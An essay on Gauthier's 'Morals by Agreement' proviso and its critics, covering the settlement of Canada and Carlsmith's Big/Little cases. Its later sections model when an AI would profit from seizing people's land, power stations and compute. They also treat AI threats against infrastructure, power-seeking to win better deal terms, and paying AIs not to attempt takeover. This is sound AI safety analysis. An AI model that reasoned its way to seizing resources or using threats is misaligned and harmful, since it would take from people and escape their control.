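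Gauthier did not think this undermined his theory. He regarded people with better technology as, in a sense, more rational, because they are better able to achieve their ends. His case for the proviso assumed equal rationality, so it did not extend to people with unequal technology. Lehning quotes him as saying that "morals arise in and from the rational agreement of equals".

This defence stretches the word "rational", since an unarmed man can reason as well as an armed one. If the gun makes Fighter more rational, then "equally rational" means roughly "equally powerful", and the proviso binds only people who were never in much danger from each other. The concession also gives the Hobbists the case of the Green People, since the Purples could attack them safely because only the Purples had the technology to cross the sea.

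The proviso also protects only people from whose cooperation one expects to gain, which might leave out many people. According to González-Castán's *El contractualismo liberal de Gauthier como falsa ideología* ("Gauthier's liberal contractarianism as false ideology"), Gauthier later wrote that Western Europeans and their descendants had no reason to expect to profit from cooperating with most overpopulated or underdeveloped countries, because the Earth's resources are finite and those countries' gains are Europe's losses. González-Castán replies that this ignores the history of conquest and exploitation. If a country has little to offer because others preyed on it, that predation is the reason the proviso does not protect it.

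### The settlement of North America

In a 1979 review of a collection of essays on political philosophy, Gauthier applied his ideas to a real case of unequal technology, Aboriginal claims in Canada. He gave two arguments that recognising Aboriginal rights would cost the European community something, but much less than the compensation Indigenous peoples were claiming.

Griffin (1981), in *Aboriginal Rights*, found no moral justification for either argument. He held that both work only if different moral principles apply to different peoples, and that the Europeans get better protection from their principles than Indigenous people get from theirs. He also noticed that Gauthier's principle required only that people who lost their land be materially no worse off, but that Gauthier went on to claim that losing it made them better off.

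A requirement to leave people no worse off resembles the full compensation that the proviso demands for the effects of someone's labour. Suppose some land is worth 10 units a year to the people who live there and would be worth 40 to settlers. Under full compensation, the settlers may take the land and pay 10. If the inhabitants could refuse to sell and the two sides split the gain equally, the settlers would pay 25. Griffin notes that customary tenure gives full property rights under Canadian law, which suggests the higher figure.

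Griffin rejected the possible reply that Indigenous peoples had already agreed by treaty to give up their land, arguing that the treaties covered only about a third of Canada and that their legal status was highly doubtful. At best they were ordinary contracts, which Parliament could set aside without Indigenous peoples' consent. An agreement that one party can cancel at will looks more like acquiescence than the voluntary bargain Gauthier's theory requires.

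Gauthier returned to the subject in *Morals by Agreement* and, according to González-Castán, proposed four signs that one way of life is superior to another: it supports more people on the same territory, and it gives them longer lives, more material comfort and a wider range of opportunities. European technology made such a life possible in North America. Gauthier concluded that the native inhabitants could not complain that the Europeans had settled without their consent. He thought they could not have given it because they could not have understood beforehand a technology that would widen their opportunities while displacing their old ways of life.

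González-Castán objects that the two societies did not share a standard of benefit. A denser population is not necessarily an advantage, and the chance to become mayor of a town is worth little to someone who can no longer hunt as he used to.

This objection is especially damaging because Gauthier defined "better" and "worse" by each person's own preferences. A hunter who prefers a shorter life on open land to a longer one in a town is worse off in the town, and the four signs are no reason to overrule him. His grandchildren may prefer the town, but they grew up there, and the parent who trains his children to want only to serve him could point to their preferences in the same way.

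The argument about consent would also excuse almost any sufficiently advanced newcomer. The greater the gap in technology, the less the weaker party understands, and the less its refusal counts. An AI far more capable than people could use the same argument against them. If it could use the power from a field to run more minds than the number of people the crop could feed, and if those minds counted as people, it could even claim the first of Gauthier's four signs.

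Goodin also thought that Gauthier's premises contained hidden moral assumptions. González-Castán reports one of Goodin's examples, in which Gauthier's bargaining rule gives a real need the same weight as a passing whim. Suppose one person wants water to drink and another wants it for a fountain. The rule requires each to concede the same fraction of what he hoped to gain, although losing half may be a disaster for the first and a slight disappointment for the second. Gauthier could answer that needs deserve extra weight only if we already hold a moral view about them. But giving every preference the same weight is also a choice, and it does the most harm to people who have almost nothing, as the victims of a stronger party often do.

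González-Castán himself objects that Gauthier treated the abilities people bring to the bargain as a natural endowment that we can describe without mentioning society. He argues that societies form people's mental and physical abilities, and he quotes Gauthier's admission that these could be seen as a social creation instead. The problem is greater for technology than for strength or intelligence. A settler's rifle gives him an advantage over the people he meets, but he would have no rifle if he were alone in the world.

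### Big and Little

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined what Gauthier's theory implies for very unequal agents, with advanced AI in mind. He imagined two men, Big and Little, stranded on an island that grows fruit worth 10 units. Big is much stronger and faster, so he takes all of it. He then beats Little to make him grow a garden worth another 5 units. After a while, Big offers to stop the beatings if Little will keep working willingly. We can assume that each can bind himself to such a deal.

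On Gauthier's view, Little should refuse and insist on bargaining from a baseline without the beatings. But that baseline may still leave Big with all the fruit, because the proviso rules out only the forced gardening. Big would have had the fruit even without Little, so taking it does not better his situation through dealing with Little.

Suppose the effort of beating Little leaves Big 1 unit worse off, so that Big has 14 and Little has nothing. If Big left him alone, Little could keep the garden, and Big would have 10 and Little 5. They could then gain nothing by working together, so the proviso would leave Big with 10, and he prefers 14. If they bargain from the position in which Big beats Little, they can end the beatings and split the 1 unit saved, so Big ends up with 14.5 and Little with 0.5. This is the acquiescence that Gauthier recommended.

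Carlsmith also considers a version of the island where the plants suffer from the presence of two people. The island would have grown fruit worth 20 units for Big alone, but with Little there, Big has at most 15 from the fruit and the garden together. It is then unclear whether the proviso forbids even the beatings, because they only bring Big closer to what he would have had without Little. Torek's case of the goods that fall on people's heads has the same structure, except that the stronger man in it takes goods rather than labour.

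Little could try to bind himself to refuse any deal based on the beatings. Carlsmith replies that Big can bind himself just as firmly to refuse any other deal. Producer and Fighter faced the same problem of rival commitments, and showing that Little does better if he commits first doesn't help. A defender of the proviso has to show that both men have reason to settle on that rule, and Carlsmith could not find an argument in Gauthier that does so. He thought they might well prefer another rule. The proviso allows disproportionate harm, as Hubin and Lambeth had noticed, and it also makes Big give up a large gain if taking it would make Little slightly worse off.

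Carlsmith had more sympathy for the exclusion of threats. Both sides lose when a threat is carried out, so two agents who can threaten each other may both be willing to give up threats if the other does too. This reasoning doesn't apply to the beatings, because Big profits from them.

Big might have accepted a rule against the beatings if he had not known which man he would be. But he does know, and Carlsmith asks why he should keep a promise he would have made in a situation he was never in. We can invent a situation to support almost any promise. An eccentric millionaire might pay people to become disposed to pull out their own hair whenever they hear a certain word. It may be rational to take the money, but people who never received the offer have no reason to start pulling out their hair.

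In another of Carlsmith's cases, Big and Little can each create one happy day for himself or two for the other. If they cooperate, each gets two, but Big can get three by burning Little alive. If Big cares only about himself, he will do so, and Gauthier's argument gives him no reason not to. Big doesn't want to cooperate, so the proviso doesn't cover his dealings with Little. He would still burn Little if doing so gave him 1.2 happy days and cooperating gave him 1.1.

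Little also can't rely on being useful if Big can fool him. Carlsmith points out that this protection depends on how well the weaker party can detect deception relative to how well the stronger party can deceive. Gauthier thought people were well enough matched at this, but an AI might not be matched with people at all.

Carlsmith's warning about AI follows from these cases. Gauthier was trying both to justify something like ordinary liberal morality and to work out how fully rational agents would behave. Someone who wants the first project to succeed may too readily believe convenient answers to the second. Carlsmith worried that people would come to expect any sufficiently intelligent AI to become a good liberal neighbour, when such an AI might stand to them as Big stands to Little. He still admired the idea of being ready to keep agreements one would have made, and thought it could help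 prevent wars, but he wouldn't count on it to protect the weak.

### When taking beats fair terms

We can calculate how much the weaker party must contribute before the stronger one prefers fair terms to taking. The calculation is an illustration and does not come from Gauthier or his critics.

Let T be what the two parties produce together, a what the weaker would make alone and b what the stronger would make alone. The surplus is T − a − b. Under the proviso the stronger party keeps b and gets half of the surplus, so its share is

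b + (T − a − b)/2 = (T − a + b)/2.

For Fighter this is (10 − 4 + 2)/2, or 4 widgets. He accepts the proviso's terms if raiding would bring him less than that, or equivalently, if the gain from raiding over working alone is less than half the surplus. In the table, their joint output varies, while Producer still makes 4 widgets alone and Fighter makes 2.

| Made together | Surplus | Fighter's share under the proviso | If raiding brings him 2.5 | If raiding brings him 6 |
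|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 7 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | Accepts | Refuses |
| 7 | 1 | 2.5 | Indifferent | Refuses |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | Refuses | Refuses |

In the last row, Producer adds nothing to what Fighter could make by himself, so T = a + b and the formula gives Fighter exactly b. Any raid that yields him a net gain is then better for him than respecting the proviso. Producer's losses do not affect this comparison, whether he loses one widget or his life.

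Producer can offer Fighter more than the proviso's terms would by giving up part of his own half of the surplus. When they make 10 widgets together, he can give Fighter up to 6 and still keep the 4 he would have made alone. If raiding would bring Fighter 5 widgets, Producer might offer him 5.5. These terms are unfair by Gauthier's standard, but Producer is still better off than if he had never met Fighter. If raiding would bring Fighter more than 6, any agreement Fighter would accept leaves Producer with less than he could have made alone.

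The calculation assumes that raids always succeed. Suppose instead a raid brings Fighter 6 widgets if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. He then prefers fair terms unless the chance of success is above two thirds. Producer can therefore protect himself by having a good lock as well as by being a useful partner. He can also join with others. Koons argued that weak people who combine may be able to exclude a strong one, provided he can't defeat the whole group.

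A longer time horizon can help Producer too. Suppose a raid would bring Fighter a single haul and permanently end the partnership. Fair cooperation gives him 2 widgets a season more than he would make alone. If he values each season at 90 per cent of the one before, that extra income is worth 20 widgets to him, so he would not give it up for a haul of 15. But if he can seize something that goes on producing, such as a field or a workshop, the extra income from the partnership has to exceed what the seized asset would bring him each season.

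### Applying the test to an AI

An AI could become more dangerous in these terms while still gaining from cooperation. Suppose it makes 100 units a year alone, people make 4, and together they make 106. The surplus is 2, so a fair, equal split gives the AI 101. If it could make 102 by running people's land and power stations itself, it would do better to take them. This could be true even if the AI hated no one and still found people useful, as long as they were worth less to it than the resources they use.

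It is also unclear what the proviso would forbid an AI to do. That depends on what the AI would have in people's absence, which, as with Gauthier's human cases, depends on how we imagine that absence. If people had never existed, nobody would have built the AI, so it would have nothing. Everything it has then comes from dealing with people, and it can never justify harming them by saying it would otherwise have ended up with less than it would have had without them. On this reading the proviso protects people almost completely.

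Suppose instead that everyone vanished tomorrow and that the AI could keep itself running. It would then have every factory, mine and data centre on Earth. The proviso therefore allows it to take them while people are still here, because doing so makes it no better off than it would be if they were gone. So whether an AI may dispossess everyone depends on how long an absence we imagine, which is the question Hubin and Lambeth raise. Spafford's device for judging how much someone has harmed another person holds fixed the benefits an agent has already provided. We could extend it to the AI's gains by supposing that the AI existed without its makers and what they had built. The AI could not then take factories, which would not exist without people, but it could still take sunlight and iron ore as freely as Big took the fruit.

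Gauthier would protect some land with the argument he used for Eve's plot. But that argument, which Torek rejected, gives the most protection to owners who use their land well, and an AI that needed a farmer's field for solar panels might use it far more productively than the farmer does.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

Several proposals would keep predation out of dealings between people and AI systems without relying on the proviso. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that people and capable AI systems with conflicting goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disable or destroy the other, although both would be better off at peace. They proposed giving such systems the basic private-law rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. People and AI systems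 could then make many small trades, each giving both sides a reason to keep the peace.

In an invented example, people have 100 units a year without an AI's help, and the AI would add 20 by working willingly. It could instead try to seize everything, which would get it 100 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. As long as the AI has no rights, its owners can keep all the proceeds of its work, so it has nothing to lose and even a 1 per cent chance of success is worth taking. If it can make contracts and gets half of what it adds, it has 10 units a year, and trying to seize everything makes sense only if the chance of success is above 10 per cent.

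Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore addresses profitable taking by making peace more profitable than taking. It also addresses predation by people on AIs, since people can currently use an AI's work without paying and can shut it down or retrain it. Whether the proviso would count this as predation again depends on what we imagine the AI would have had without its makers.

The rights protect people only while the AI gains enough from trade. Even an AI that is better than people at everything may gain something by trading with them, because effort spent on one task is unavailable for another. But to deter the AI, half the surplus from trade has to exceed what it could gain by taking people's resources. An AI that can copy itself has less use for other workers and more use for the chips and electricity that copies need. Property rights might also make the problem worse over time, if the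 AI spends its earnings on improving its chance of winning a later fight. People would also have to be able to enforce the law against it.

### Boundaries and threats

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed using boundaries to choose the baseline for a bargain. A boundary, in his sense, is what separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or a nation's border. The baseline would be what each party has when nobody crosses anyone else's boundary.

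Defining predation as crossing a boundary has an advantage over Gauthier's test, because we don't have to imagine a world without one of the parties. Big's beatings cross Little's boundary whether the island would have grown 10 units of fruit for Big alone or 20. The trance-inducing Dr. Demento crosses his victims' boundaries even if they never find out. A farmer's field is a harder case. An AI may not cover it with solar panels if it lies inside the farmer's boundary, but deciding whether it does raises the question of who owns the land again. The proposal also only defines predation, so an AI that could profit from crossing a boundary would need some further reason not to.

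A bargainer who gives in to threats encourages people to make them, so some researchers have looked for bargaining rules under which making threats brings no benefit. One such rule, the ROSE value, also dates from 2022 and is meant to keep agents from gaining better terms by threatening to do things that would hurt themselves as well as others.

In the original example, a rule that ignored such threats would disregard Fighter's threat to kill Producer but would still count the raid, because Fighter gains from raiding even if nobody bargains. The rule could therefore raise Producer's share from 4.5 widgets to 5, but not to the 6 that the proviso would give him.

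The same division applies to an AI. It might threaten to wreck a power grid that it depends on unless people give it more computing power. If people are known to refuse all such demands, the AI gains nothing by making them. It might instead take the computing power directly and keep it. Refusing demands won't prevent that, because the AI isn't demanding anything.

### Whether to pay an AI for what it could seize

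In 2025 Lukas Finnveden and others discussed making deals with AI systems whose goals may conflict with those of their developers. A developer might promise an AI resources for its own use in return for honest work, or for revealing that its goals differ from the intended ones. Such deals are most promising with a system too weak to be confident of taking power, since it could gain from an agreement and would run a real risk of failing if it tried to take power instead.

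The size of the payment raises Gauthier's question again. In the earlier example, where people have 100 units a year and the AI can add 20, there are at least three ways to set it. The developer could ignore what the AI might seize and pay 10 units, half of what the AI adds. Or the developer could pay 10 units, but pay more if the AI would otherwise prefer to attempt seizure. This treats seizure as Binmore treated leaving the talks. Or the developer could use what the AI expects to gain from seizure as the baseline and add half the surplus.

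| Chance that the AI could seize everything | Payment ignoring seizure | Payment with seizure as an exit | Payment with seizure as the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 15% | 10 (refused) | 15 | 25 |
| 40% | 10 (refused) | 40 | 50 |

The figures assume that the AI cares only about the average amount it can expect. An AI that preferred a guaranteed 10 units to a one-in-five chance of 100 would settle for less.

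If the AI's chance of success is 5 per cent, the developer need not reward its ability to seize anything, because an offer of 10 units is more than the 5 the AI could expect from trying. At 15 per cent, an offer of 10 fails, however fair. Offering 15 or a little more would be acquiescence, but people would keep about 105 units, compared with the 85 they could expect if the AI tried. Gauthier would advise the weaker party to make that offer.

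But the way the AI's share depends on its power also affects what it does before the deal. If seizure is the baseline, the AI gets another unit for each percentage point added to its chance of success, starting from zero, so it has a reason to acquire power that it never means to use. If seizure is only an exit, extra power gets it nothing until its chance passes 10 per cent. This supports Gauthier's argument that rewarding predation invites more of it, and gives people a good reason to ignore the AI's ability to seize things for as long as they safely can.

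Koons's bare-handed baseline suggests a compromise, in which the developer pays according to what the AI could have seized on a fixed date and ignores any power it acquires later. The AI then has no reason to seek power to get better terms. But it would still compare the agreement with what it could take now. If its chance of success rose from 5 to 40 per cent after the deal, a promise of 10 units would no longer be enough to keep it to the agreement. Better security avoids this problem by lowering the chance of success, and it makes all three payments easier to keep to.

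A deal with a weak AI also depends on trust in the developer. The AI does its part now and the developer does its part later, perhaps after other systems have made the AI obsolete. By then the AI may have no way to punish a broken promise, and a purely selfish developer would have no reason to keep its word. So the AI, like Producer dealing with Fighter, needs a partner who keeps fair agreements even with someone too weak to enforce them.
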